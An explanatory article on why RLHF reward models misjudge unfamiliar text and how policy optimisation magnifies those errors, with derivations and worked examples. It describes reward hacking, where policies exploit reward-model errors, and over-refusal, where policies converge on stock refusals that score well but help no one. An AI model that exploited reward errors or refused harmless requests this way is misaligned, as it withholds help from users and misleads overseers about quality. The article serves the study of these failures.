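# Why Reward Models Fail on Unfamiliar Text, and What This Does to RLHF

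## How a reward model is trained from comparisons and used in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) adjusts a language model so that people prefer its answers. People compare responses, a second network called the reward model learns to predict their choices by scoring each response, and further training pushes the language model towards high scores. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude were both trained this way. The method works only if the scores still reflect quality in the text the language model learns to write, and sometimes they don't. *Sequence to Sequence Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Ji and colleagues, 2024) reports that two language models trained against a numerical reward for safety converged on replies such as "sorry but I cannot assist with that". These refusals scored well for safety, but the answers became much less useful.

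The standard RLHF pipeline comes from three OpenAI papers published between 2019 and 2022, and most of the ways it can fail can be seen in how it is built.

### Collecting comparisons

Training starts from a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers. For InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write example answers and fine-tuned GPT-3 on them (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). In reinforcement learning terms, a language model is a policy, a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. This starting model is called the reference policy.

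The contractors then ranked four to nine responses to each prompt. A ranking of K responses contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so a contractor who ranks nine responses provides 36 comparisons after reading the prompt once. About 33,000 prompts went into the reward model's training data. Rankings have a practical advantage over absolute scores, which people found hard to give consistently, according to *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the earliest of the three papers. In its tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful as scores.

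Even so, the labels are noisy. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also split them into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted the preferences of the labelers they were trained on with 72.4% accuracy, and those of the held-out group with 69.6%. A reward model that is working properly therefore predicts a labeler's preference correctly about 70% of the time on familiar text, which is the baseline for judging accuracy on unfamiliar text.

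### Fitting the reward model

The reward model begins as a copy of a language model. Such a network reads the prompt and the response token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one) and computes at each position a hidden state, a long vector that represents the text so far. An ordinary language model has a last layer, the unembedding, which turns the hidden state into one number for every token in the vocabulary, and the probabilities of the next token follow from those numbers. To build a reward model, engineers remove this layer and put in its place a scalar head, a linear layer with a single output:

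r(x, y) = w · h(x, y) + b

Here x is the prompt, y the response, h the hidden state at the last token, w a list of weights of the same length as h, and b a constant. The 2019 paper used a version of GPT-2 with hidden states 1,280 numbers long and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a single score replaced 50,257 outputs, one for each token. The weights in w start at random. The score can depend only on information in h, and two responses get the same score if their hidden states differ only in directions to which w gives no weight.

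Something has to tie these numbers to human choices, and that is the job of the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF Deciphered*, set out the derivation. Give each response a weight equal to e raised to its score. The probability that a person prefers A to B is then A's share of the combined weight, which simplifies to a function of the difference between the scores:

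P(A preferred to B) = e^r(x, A) / (e^r(x, A) + e^r(x, B)) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that 73 people in 100 would choose A.

Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's actual choice:

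loss = −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected))

If the labeler chose A, the loss on this pair is 0.31. If the labeler chose B, it is 1.31. Training raises the chosen response's score relative to the other's, and the strength of this push equals one minus the predicted probability of the labeler's choice, so it is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second. Once the preferred response leads by 5 points, the predicted probability is above 0.99, and the pair has almost no further effect on the scores.

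The formula uses only the difference between two scores. Scores of 102 and 101 fit the data exactly as well as 2 and 1, so a score of 2 means nothing by itself. For this reason, Ouyang and colleagues shifted the finished scores by a constant so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero. The loss also never compares answers to different prompts, because both answers in every pair are to the same prompt.

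### Optimising the policy

The simplest way to use a reward model is best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference policy, scores them all and keeps the highest-scoring one. This does not change the policy's weights. In one baseline, Zhou and colleagues used n = 8 and then fine-tuned the language model on the selected responses.

Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, the policy wrote summaries of Reddit posts and received for each one the reward

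R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x))

where π is the policy in training and π_ref the reference policy. The logarithm is positive when training has made a response more probable than it was at the start, and β sets the price of that increase. Averaged over the responses that the policy now writes, the logarithm is the KL divergence between the two policies. It is zero when they are identical and grows as they part, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Best-of-n sampling moves at most log n − (n − 1)/n nats from the reference policy, or about 1.2 nats for n = 8. In the 2019 paper's experiments on writing style, reinforcement learning went to 6 nats in one task and 10 in the other.

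Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It deters the policy from settling on a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those on which the reward model trained. How tightly it does so depends on β, because the policy that maximises the penalised reward has a known form:

π*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · e^(r(x, y)/β)

For responses A and B, which scored 2 and 1, full optimisation with β at 0.5 multiplies the odds of A against B by e², about 7.4. With β at 0.1, the factor is e¹⁰, about 22,000.

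No one can compute this ideal policy directly, since that would require scoring every possible response. It is usually approximated with proximal policy optimisation (PPO). The policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward model scores each completed response. Another network, the value function, estimates the reward expected from each point in the text. A token's advantage is roughly the amount by which the outcome exceeded that estimate, and the update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. PPO also clips the update, so that once the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one has moved outside a narrow band around 1 in the favoured direction, moving it further does not improve the objective. Clipping limits individual steps, but many small steps can still move the policy far from its starting point,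 and only the KL penalty discourages that total change.

Nobody reads the responses during this stage. The 31,000 prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used for it had no human labels, so the reward model's score was the only measure of a response's quality.

### Kinds of unfamiliar input

An out-of-distribution input is a prompt or response of a kind that is rare or absent in the reward model's training data. Chaudhari and colleagues describe the problem with two fractions: the share of all possible prompts that received feedback (context coverage) and the share of all possible responses to those prompts that did (output coverage). Both are tiny. Stiennon and colleagues released about 65,000 comparisons and allowed summaries of up to roughly 48 tokens, while a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens permits about 10²¹⁶ strings of that length. This count overstates the difficulty, because nearly all of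 those strings are gibberish that no policy would write, and a network that generalises does not need to see each one. It matters more that the data contain the kinds of response the policy will later produce.

A prompt is new if it is unlike those in the data, even if the responses to it are ordinary. A response can be new in style even when the prompt is familiar, for instance when it comes from another language model that phrases things differently. *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) calls these prompt shift and response shift, and lists updates to the model during training among the causes of response shift. A new domain usually changes both, as when a reward model trained on summaries of Reddit posts has to judge summaries of news articles.

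A reward model can still work well after that last change. When Stiennon and colleagues tested it, their larger reward model agreed with labelers on 66.5% of the news comparisons, almost as often as the labelers agreed with one another (66.9%). New responses seem to be the greater danger. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) measured accuracy and calibration (whether a model's confidence matches how often it is right) and found reward models more sensitive to shifts in responses than to shifts in prompts.

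This is a problem for RLHF because training a policy produces new kinds of responses even when the prompts stay the same. Suppose the reference policy refuses a harmless question once in 10,000 responses. A data set of 20,000 responses to such questions would contain about two refusals, far too few to determine how the reward model scores them. If the reward model happens to score refusals 3 points above every other answer, and β is 0.3, the formula for the ideal policy multiplies the odds of a refusal by e¹⁰. The optimised policy then refuses about 69% of the time. Even with the penalty in force throughout, most of the responses the reward model has to score are now of a kind that was almost absent from its training data.

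The 2019 paper predicted "a large distributional shift" of this sort and proposed collecting new comparisons as the policy changed. The version with fresh data retrained the reward model 19 times during a run. On Reddit summaries, labelers preferred the resulting policy 71% of the time over one trained only on comparisons from the original model. On the style tasks, the two policies did about equally well. Ouyang and colleagues also describe repeatedly collecting comparisons and training new reward models, though most of their comparison data still came from supervised policies.

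### What "collapse" refers to

Reward model collapse occurs when a reward model's scores are no longer related to quality on out-of-distribution inputs. It takes two forms, which cause different kinds of harm.

In one kind of failure, the reward model gives good and bad answers nearly the same score. If a good and a bad answer to an unfamiliar prompt score 0.44 and 0.40, the Bradley-Terry probability that the good one is preferred is 0.51, barely better than chance. PPO then computes almost no advantage for either answer. The KL penalty becomes the main term in the reward, and it favours the reference policy, so the policy learns almost nothing about quality from such prompts.

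In the other failure, the scores stay well apart but in the wrong order. If a bad answer scores 3 points above a good one, the reward model predicts a 0.95 probability that a labeler would prefer the bad answer, and training moves the policy towards it as readily as towards a real improvement. Stiennon and colleagues found that under heavy optimisation, the predictions of an early version of their reward model became anti-correlated with labelers' preferences. Crowding is fairly easy to notice because anyone can check the spread of the scores without asking a labeler. The spread still looks normal when the model confidently misranks answers, so finding this failure takes fresh human judgements or some other standard of quality.

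Researchers also use the word "collapse" for two different phenomena. *Reward Collapse in Aligning Large Language Models* (2023) describes reward models that, late in training, give the responses to every prompt the same distribution of scores. Scores for short stories about a best friend should spread over a continuous range, while scores for answers to a question about the capital of New Zealand should be either high or low. A ranking-based loss uses only the order of the responses, so it does not teach the model to space the scores differently for the two prompts. The paper traces the effect to this objective and proposes one that takes the prompt into account. This problem with the spacing of scores arises during training and can occur even when the responses are ordered correctly and none of the text is unfamiliar.

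The other phenomenon occurs in the policy. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) uses "distribution collapse" to mean that a language model's outputs lose fluency and diversity, with lower entropy and more repetition. Maximising reward without a KL penalty causes this even if the reward is perfect, because the best strategy is to put all probability on the single highest-scoring response. The paper therefore treats distribution collapse as a separate problem from a badly specified reward, though it acknowledges that exploiting the reward makes the collapse worse. In practice, distribution collapse is easy to confuse with reward model collapse. A policy that answers everything with one stock refusal has lost its diversity, but whether its reward model has also collapsed depends on how people would rank that refusal against the answers it replaced.

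## What comparisons leave undetermined about unfamiliar text

A reward model can rank every pair in its training data correctly and still misrank new text, even without a bug or a bad data set. Many scoring functions fit the same comparisons equally well but rank responses outside those comparisons differently. The function that training produces depends on the network's hidden states, its starting weights and the optimiser.

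### Score levels across prompts

Because the Bradley-Terry loss uses only score differences between answers to the same prompt, every prompt can have its own offset. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, write this freedom as

r′(x, y) = r(x, y) + C(x)

where C can be any function of the prompt alone.

The offset C(x), which comparisons leave undetermined for each prompt, does little harm to policy training on its own. Best-of-n sampling only compares answers to the same prompt. In the formula for the ideal policy, C(x) multiplies the weight of every response by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are normalised to sum to one. C(x) causes problems when someone compares scores across prompts, for instance to set a threshold below which an answer counts as bad, or combines several reward models. Eisenstein and colleagues wanted to take the median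 score of five reward models, which is meaningless if each model has its own C(x). They added a small penalty on the square of the sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls scores of 102 and 101 towards 0.5 and −0.5. The models then share a zero point, but the level of a score still does not measure quality, because two excellent answers to one prompt and two dreadful answers to another are both pairs whose scores end up centred near zero.

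Comparisons between answers to different prompts would supply the missing information. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) tested such comparisons in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, using an open-source reward model in place of human labelers. Reward models trained on cross-prompt pairs chose better answers out of 500 candidates than those trained on same-prompt pairs. The gain was largest when the two answers to a prompt had been similar in quality. Sun and colleagues attribute the gain to more accurate labels. Answers to different prompts tend to differ more in quality, so a noisy labeler ranks them correctly more often. In their worked example, a tenfold increase in the variance of quality raises the share of correct labels from 67.5% to 84.3%. The benefit of cross-prompt pairs may not hold with human labelers, though. The simulated labeler scores all answers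 on a single scale, but a person asked whether a good poem is better than a correct proof may have no such scale.

### How one comparison changes the score of an unseen response

The effect of a training pair on other text is easiest to work out if the hidden states stay fixed and only the scalar head trains. Let h⁺ be the hidden state of the chosen response and h⁻ that of the rejected one. The constant b cancels in the difference, so the loss on the pair is

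loss = −log σ(w · (h⁺ − h⁻))

Its gradient with respect to w is −(1 − p)(h⁺ − h⁻), where p is the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. A step of gradient descent with step size η moves the head against the gradient:

w_new = w + η(1 − p)(h⁺ − h⁻)

Now take some other response, with hidden state h̄, that appears nowhere in the data. Its score is w · h̄ + b, so the same step changes it by

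Δr = η(1 − p) · [h̄ · (h⁺ − h⁻)]

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) derive this rule in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*. The factor η(1 − p) is positive and the same for every unseen response, so only the inner product differs between them. The score rises if h̄ lies more in the direction of the chosen response than of the rejected one, and falls if the opposite is true, regardless of the unseen response's quality.

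If h̄ is orthogonal to h⁺ − h⁻ for every training pair, its score stays where the random starting weights put it. The direction representing the prompt's topic may be close to this case, because both responses in a pair usually share a topic. With 1,280 dimensions and tens of thousands of comparisons, few directions are likely to go completely untrained. But paired responses may differ only slightly along many directions, and training barely changes the weights along those. An unfamiliar response can have a large component along one of them.

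Extrapolation can also succeed. Razin and colleagues trained reward models to prefer four handwritten expressions of agreement with a statement to four expressions of disagreement, then tested them on paraphrases. Models with a scalar head ranked the paraphrases perfectly, whereas implicit reward models got nearly all of them wrong. The researchers trained the whole network, so the hidden states also changed, which added terms to the update that depend on the architecture. The rule above was therefore not exact, but the results still matched its predictions.

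Much therefore depends on the hidden states, which come mostly from pretraining. Eisenstein and colleagues tested how much they matter by pretraining five copies of the language model T5 from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuning each copy five times. The 25 resulting reward models of each size performed almost equally well on familiar data. At the largest size, their accuracy on Reddit summaries averaged 71.4%, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Yet when two models with different pretraining seeds each picked the best of 16 responses, they disagreed more than half the time.

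That figure somewhat overstates the disagreement, since several of the 16 may be about equally good, in which case a tiny difference decides the winner. Two other results are stronger evidence that the 25 reward models disagree, even though they all learned from the same comparisons. One model's winner scored significantly lower under models with a different pretraining seed than under models with the same seed. And when the researchers ran RLHF against one of the models, the 25 models' rankings of the policy's new responses became less and less alike.

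### An example with two features

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) points out that a preference label records which response won but not which of its properties made it win. Suppose the hidden state consists of only two numbers, quality and length, and in every training pair the chosen response is one unit better and one unit longer than the rejected one. Then h⁺ − h⁻ is always (1, 1).

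A head with weights (w₁, w₂) gives the chosen response a lead of w₁ + w₂. The heads (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) all produce a lead of 1 and a loss of 0.31 on every pair, although (1, 0) rewards only quality and (0, 1) only length. Gradient descent from zero adds a multiple of (1, 1) at each step, so the two weights stay equal. At (0.5, 0.5), they form the minimum-norm head, which is the shortest weight vector that gives a lead of 1.

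The reward model with weights (0.5, 0.5) ranks every training pair correctly. But it gives a good short answer with features (2, 1) a score of 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, and a bad long one with features (0, 6) a score of 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3.0. It therefore gives the bad answer a probability of σ(1.5), or 0.82, of being preferred. Each training pair raised an answer's score in proportion to the inner product of its features with (1, 1). That product is 3 for the good answer and 6 for the bad one, so training raised the bad answer's score by twice as much.

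A million more pairs with the difference (1, 1) would still leave the weights equal. Among heads with a lead of 1, those that put more than five sevenths of the weight on quality rank the two new answers correctly, but nothing in the data favours them. A different kind of pair would help. If a labeler also prefers an answer that is one unit better and one unit *shorter*, the head with the smallest norm and a lead of at least 1 on both kinds of pair is (1, 0), which ignores length.

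### Why scores grow and confidence grows with them

Training with the Bradley-Terry loss does not stop at (0.5, 0.5). If a head ranks all the pairs correctly, doubling it doubles every lead and lowers the loss. The ranking of the new answers stays wrong, and the model becomes more certain of it:

| Head | Loss on each training pair | Probability that the bad long answer is better |
|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5) | 0.31 | 0.82 |
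| (1, 1) | 0.13 | 0.95 |
| (2, 2) | 0.018 | 0.998 |
| (5, 5) | 0.00005 | above 0.999999 |

Data are called linearly separable if some head ranks every pair correctly. No finite head then minimises the loss. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) prove that, with fixed features, the head after t steps of gradient descent is approximately ŵ log t, where ŵ is the max-margin head, the shortest w for which w · (h⁺ − h⁻) is at least 1 on every pair. The head therefore keeps growing in length, while the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/t. This happens because the update contains the factor 1 − p, which is about e^(−m) for a pair with a large lead m. The pairs with the smallest leads soon supply nearly all of the gradient, and they alone determine the final direction. Each tenfold increase in the number of steps adds about 2.3 to their lead.

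The head's direction settles far more slowly than the loss falls. In the two-feature example, suppose one pair in 10,000 has the difference (1, −1) and the rest have (1, 1). The max-margin head is then (1, 0), so in the limit gradient descent learns to ignore length. Starting from zero with a step size of 1, it brings the average loss below 0.001 within 1,000 steps. But it takes about five million steps to rank the good short answer above the bad long one, and an engineer watching the loss would have stopped training long before then.

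Larger scores also weaken the KL penalty. The ideal policy depends on r/β, so doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. With β at 0.5, the head (0.5, 0.5) multiplies the odds of the bad long answer against the good short one by e³, about 20. The head (2, 2) multiplies them by e¹², about 160,000. Eisenstein and colleagues' penalty on the sum of two scores does not keep the scores small, because 50 and −50 sum to zero. Penalizing the size of the weights or stopping training early does keep them small.

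Real labels contradict one another, so a head trained on fixed hidden states usually cannot fit them all. When it can't, its best-fitting weight vector has a finite length. A network that trains all its weights may have enough capacity to fit the contradictory labels too, and the scores can then start growing again.

The theorem also applies only to gradient descent, but engineers commonly train large networks with Adam, which adapts the step size for each weight. *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data* (2024) proves that Adam tends towards a different max-margin head, the one whose largest weight is as small as possible. This difference can reverse a ranking. If every training pair differs by 3 in quality and 1 in length, gradient descent tends towards the direction of (0.3, 0.1) and scores the good short answer at 0.7 and the bad long one at 0.6. Adam tends towards (0.25, 0.25), which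 scores them at 0.75 and 1.5. Adam's result also depends on the training setup, since *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data* (2025) constructs data sets on which Adam, given one example at a time, tends towards the same head as gradient descent.

The survey *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) notes that only some directions that fit the training data generalise well, and that standard bounds favour those with large margins. Those bounds cover only new examples from the same distribution as the training data. For other text, accuracy depends on whether the max-margin direction happens to rank it correctly. Razin and colleagues prove this for a simple case with fixed hidden states and one-token responses, where after enough gradient descent the scalar head correctly ranks every new pair that the max-margin direction ranks correctly.

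### The size of the space of text

More comparisons would narrow the range of functions that fit, but there are far too many possible responses to cover one by one. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000¹⁰⁰ sequences of 100 tokens, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. Ten million comparisons between 20 million different responses would cover about one in 10⁴⁶³ of them. Even if only one sequence in 10⁴⁰⁰ made sense, there would still be about 10⁷⁰ sensible sequences.

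Text is also discrete. A response of 100 tokens has about five million neighbours that differ from it in a single token. Most of these changes produce nonsense or make little difference, but changing a digit or removing a "not" can make a correct answer wrong. No string lies halfway between the two versions, so a reward model can interpolate only among hidden states, where the two versions may be close together. With a linear head, the gap between their scores is at most the length of the weight vector w times the distance between their hidden states. If the network represents the right and wrong answers almost identically, their scores will be close unless w is very long.

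Because any data set covers only a tiny share of text, Chaudhari and colleagues conclude that many functions fit the feedback perfectly and that almost all of them are wrong about the true reward elsewhere. This is true as a count of functions, but it doesn't give the odds that a trained network is wrong, because training does not pick a function at random. Razin and colleagues' paraphrase test shows that a pretrained network can apply a preference to new wording. Since the comparisons leave so many functions possible, any success on unfamiliar text has to depend on how the network generalises as well as on the comparisons.

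### When few comparisons per response are enough

Sun and colleagues ask why the Bradley-Terry model works at all on such sparse data. The model suits tournaments such as chatbot arenas, where people vote between the answers of two language models. In one arena, 130 models had received more than 1.7 million votes, and each had been in over 26,000 comparisons on average. Estimating N separate scores from random pairings takes at least on the order of N log N comparisons, or about 200,000 for 20,000 responses. Preference data often contain only N/2 comparisons, or 10,000 in this case, because each response appears once. Rankings like those Ouyang and colleagues collected compare each response with several others, but only with responses to the same prompt, so no chain of comparisons links one prompt to another. A reward model also mostly has to score responses that were never compared with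 any other, which an arena never has to do.

We therefore can't fit a separate score for each response, and must compute scores from features that responses share. Sun and colleagues prove that this can work if the true reward is a smooth function of a known embedding (a vector of features, such as a hidden state) and few of the compared pairs are so lopsided that the outcome is nearly certain. As the data grow, a suitable neural network, fitted closely enough, then predicts the preference probabilities ever more accurately. Its score differences approach the true ones, so the scores become correct up to an additive constant. Lopsided pairs are a problem because we learn little about how far apart two responses are when one is almost certain to win, as when a superb answer is compared with gibberish. The bound on the error in a score difference therefore contains the factor 1/(p(1 − p)),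 where p is the probability that one response is preferred. This factor is 4 when p is 0.5 and about 100 when p is 0.99.

The proof justifies the method only for familiar text, because it bounds the average error over pairs like those in the data. The guarantee doesn't cover a policy that moves to other kinds of response. If every pair compares responses to the same prompt, the guarantee also doesn't cover how reward levels compare across prompts. And when the embedding is large, the bound shrinks extremely slowly as data is added. For a twice-differentiable reward, under the theorem's most favourable assumption about lopsided pairs, halving the bound's main term takes about 11 times as much data in 10 dimensions. In the 1,280 dimensions of the early GPT-2 reward model, it takes more than 10⁹⁶ times as much. This is a worst case, and a reward that depends on only a few directions in the embedding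 may be much easier to learn. Still, the theorem can't explain how accurate reward models become with tens of thousands of comparisons.

The proof also assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula describes how labelers choose. Sun and colleagues describe one way this could hold, in which each response has a fixed value, each labeler misjudges that value by a personal bias, and the difference between two such biases follows a logistic distribution. If the difference instead follows a normal distribution, the result is Thurstone's 1927 model, whose curve has a slightly different shape. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends treating Bradley-Terry as a local approximation to a complex feedback process.

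When the approximation fails, for instance because preferences are intransitive, the scores depend on which responses people compared, even with unlimited data. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) proves that the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward then changes with the distribution of responses. The scores that best fit the reference policy's responses may therefore not be the best fit for the trained policy's responses.

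Sun and colleagues then argue that exact scores may be unnecessary. To choose the best of several responses, a reward model only has to rank them correctly, which they call order consistency. Any increasing transformation of the true reward preserves this ranking. They prove that a model that agrees closely enough with noisy labels also agrees with the true order, if labelers make fewer mistakes when responses differ more in quality. The required agreement is high, at 99% of the labels in one setting of the theorem's constants. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models matched about 72%.

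Best-of-n sampling, which Sun and colleagues used to test their reward models, only needs the scores to put responses in the right order. RLHF with a KL penalty also depends on the gaps between scores, which determine how strongly the policy favours one response over another. Doubling every score keeps the order the same but squares the factor by which the ideal policy changes the odds between two responses.

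If the goal is only to rank responses correctly, other training objectives also work. Sun and colleagues trained an ordinary classifier to predict, from one response at a time, whether it had been chosen or rejected, and used the log-odds as the score. Over more than 12,000 runs with simulated labels, the classifiers generally did better than Bradley-Terry models. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but most human data has a higher error rate than that.

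### Which problems come from the Bradley-Terry model

Training a reward model on ratings with squared error, instead of on comparisons, shows which faults come from the Bradley-Terry model and which are common to learned scorers. Comparisons within a prompt determine only the differences between scores, so adding a constant to every score for that prompt doesn't change the fit. Ratings remove this freedom because they also fix the level of the scores. The freedom comes from comparing answers only within a prompt, so Thurstone's model has it too.

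Squared error also stops scores from growing endlessly, because it has a finite minimum. Soudry and colleagues note that when many solutions fit equally well, gradient descent from zero reaches the shortest one. On separable data, scores grow endlessly under any loss that keeps falling as the correct answer's lead increases. This includes the loss Sun and colleagues use to train their classifier on single responses, so the growth is not specific to pairwise comparison.

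Extrapolation and the size of the space of text remain problems with ratings. If a response with features (0, 0) is rated 0 and one with (1, 1) is rated 1, the shortest head that fits both is again (0.5, 0.5), and it again scores the good short answer at 1.5 and the bad long one at 3.0. Eisenstein and colleagues saw a real case of this sort in one task, where they trained scorers on labels for individual examples to judge whether a summary was consistent with its source. These scorers were about 90% accurate on familiar data, but policies tuned against them wrote summaries that were too short.

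## The theory of how policy optimisation magnifies reward errors

Policy training raises the probability of high-scoring responses, including those that score highly by mistake. This matters because a wrong score does harm only if the policy writes the response that receives it. Researchers describe this effect by distinguishing the proxy reward, the score that training maximises, from the gold reward, the standard by which they judge the result. Overoptimisation is the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls.

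### The optimum of the penalised objective

Fix a prompt, and let π(y) be the probability that the policy writes response y. RLHF with a KL penalty maximises the mean score minus β times the KL divergence:

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

Both terms are averages over π, so they combine into one:

−β Σ π(y) log(π(y) / (π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β)))

The products π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) do not sum to one. Dividing them by their total, Z, turns them into a probability distribution:

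π*(y) = π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β) / Z

In terms of π*, the objective equals β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*). The first term does not depend on the policy. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the only optimal policy. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) derive the same form differently in *Catastrophic Goodhart* and call it an exponential tilting of the original distribution.

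Each score r is the gold reward g plus an error ε. The factor e^(r/β) is then e^(g/β) · e^(ε/β), so a point of error raises a response's probability as much as a point of gold reward. Errors that average zero over the reference policy's responses therefore have a positive average over the trained policy's responses.

The damage depends on which responses the errors affect. Suppose g and e are independent and normally distributed over the reference policy's responses, with variances v and s². Tilting raises the mean of g by v/β and the mean of e by s²/β, so only a fraction v/(v + s²) of the gain in proxy reward is real, but the gold reward keeps rising however small β becomes. The outcome is worse when poor responses are the ones with large overestimates. As 1/β increases, the ideal policy's mean gold reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between gold and proxy reward over that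 policy's current responses. The gold reward rises as long as better responses tend to get higher proxy rewards. Overoptimisation begins when the covariance turns negative, because further optimisation then lowers the gold reward.

### One misjudged response in 10,000

In a simple example, a reference policy writes three kinds of answer. Ordinary answers have probability 0.90, and their proxy and gold rewards are both 0. Good answers have probability 0.0999, and both rewards are 1. Answers that the reward model misjudges have probability 0.0001, with a proxy reward of 10 and a gold reward of −1.

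At β = 1, the formula multiplies the probability of the misjudged kind by e¹⁰, about 22,000, which gives a weight of 2.20. The good answers get a weight of 0.0999 × e, or 0.27, and the ordinary ones stay at 0.90. The weights sum to 3.37, so the misjudged kind makes up 65% of the ideal policy's output.

| Policy | Ordinary | Good | Misjudged | Mean proxy reward | Mean gold reward | KL divergence (nats) |
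|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 90.0% | 9.99% | 0.01% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| β = 4 | 87.4% | 12.5% | 0.1% | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.005 |
| β = 2 | 83.4% | 15.3% | 1.4% | 0.29 | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| β = 1.5 | 76.7% | 16.6% | 6.7% | 0.84 | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| β = 1 | 26.7% | 8.0% | 65.3% | 6.61 | −0.57 | 5.4 |

The gold reward peaks at about 0.14, near β = 2.1, and then falls steeply. If the reward model had correctly scored the third kind at −1, the policy at β = 1 would have reached a gold reward of 0.23. The final KL divergence of 5.4 nats would not reveal the problem either, since OpenAI's 2019 experiments on writing style reached higher values.

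Testing the reward model before optimising the policy would hardly reveal the problem. Among 10,000 random pairs of the reference policy's answers, about two include an answer that the reward model misjudges. If we count only pairs whose answers differ in quality, the reward model ranks 99.9% of them correctly. With human labels, the error would be too small to detect, because an accuracy of 70% measured on 10,000 pairs has a standard error of almost half a percentage point. But the same reward model, with unchanged weights, is right on only 9% of pairs of answers from the policy trained at β = 1.

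The formula describes the end point of training, but PPO may stop well short of it because it learns only from the responses it samples. The reference policy would produce only about three misjudged answers in response to 31,000 prompts. Best-of-n sampling is safer still because it can multiply a response's probability by at most n. With n = 8, it would select a misjudged answer less than 0.1% of the time.

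### How coverage limits the damage

The example suggests that, in general, the harm depends on the size of the errors in the training data and on how far the policy has moved towards them. Tang, Chen and He (2026) make this precise in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*. They split the gap between the objective an engineer measures on sampled responses and the objective under the true reward into three parts.

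- Sampling error comes from measuring on a finite number of prompts and responses.
- KL clipping error arises because engineers often cap extreme values of the log ratio between the two policies to keep training stable, which changes the penalty.
- Reward-shift error is the reward model's average error on the policy's own responses.

The bound on the reward-shift error is

|mean error on the policy's responses| ≤ C × (root-mean-square error on the reward model's training distribution)

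where C is the coverage coefficient. To compute it, take the ratio of a response's probability under the policy to its probability in the training data, square it, average over the training distribution and take the square root. C is 1 when the two distributions are the same, and it grows when the policy favours responses that the data rarely contain. The proof rewrites the mean error as an average over the training distribution of this ratio times the error, and then applies the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality.

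If the preference data in the three-class example come from the reference policy, the root-mean-square error is √(0.0001 × 11²), or 0.11. C is 1.7 at β = 2 and 65 at β = 1. The upper bound on the mean overestimate is therefore 0.19 at β = 2 and 7.2 at β = 1, while the true values are 0.15 and 7.2. (Tang and colleagues assume rewards between 0 and 1, but this step holds on any scale.) The bound is almost exact at β = 1 because the policy has moved most of its probability to the responses where the reward is wrong. A reward model with a small average error in training can therefore lead to a policy far worse than the one it started from.

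Adding prompts to the evaluation reduces the sampling error but not the clipping error or the reward-shift error. With 10,000 prompts, one response to each, β = 0.1 and a cap of 5 on the log ratio, the sampling error is below 0.06 with 95% confidence. A looser cap reduces the clipping error but makes the samples noisier. Tang and colleagues recommend a cap that clips a set fraction of the samples, which is about 6% with these numbers and gets smaller as the evaluation grows. Fitting the reward model better or collecting preferences on responses closer to those of the current policy can reduce the reward-shift error. The coefficient C is at most the product of a factor for the change in prompts and a factor for the change in responses, which helps show where new comparisons are most needed.

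For real language models, the bound is usually too loose to be reassuring. When the preference data come from the reference policy and the prompts are the same, C is at least e^(KL/2). At a KL of 10 nats, C is at least 148, so for rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound carries no information unless the root-mean-square error is below 0.007. This error also cannot be calculated from the preference labels, because it is defined by comparing each score with the true reward. The theorem gives only an upper bound, so it does not show whether a given policy will find the errors.

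### Pessimism about unfamiliar responses

An alternative is to treat learned rewards for unfamiliar responses with caution when choosing the policy. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, study a setting in which each response has known, fixed features, the true reward is a weighted sum of those features, and labelers choose according to the Bradley-Terry model. The policy has no KL penalty and picks the response with the highest learned reward.

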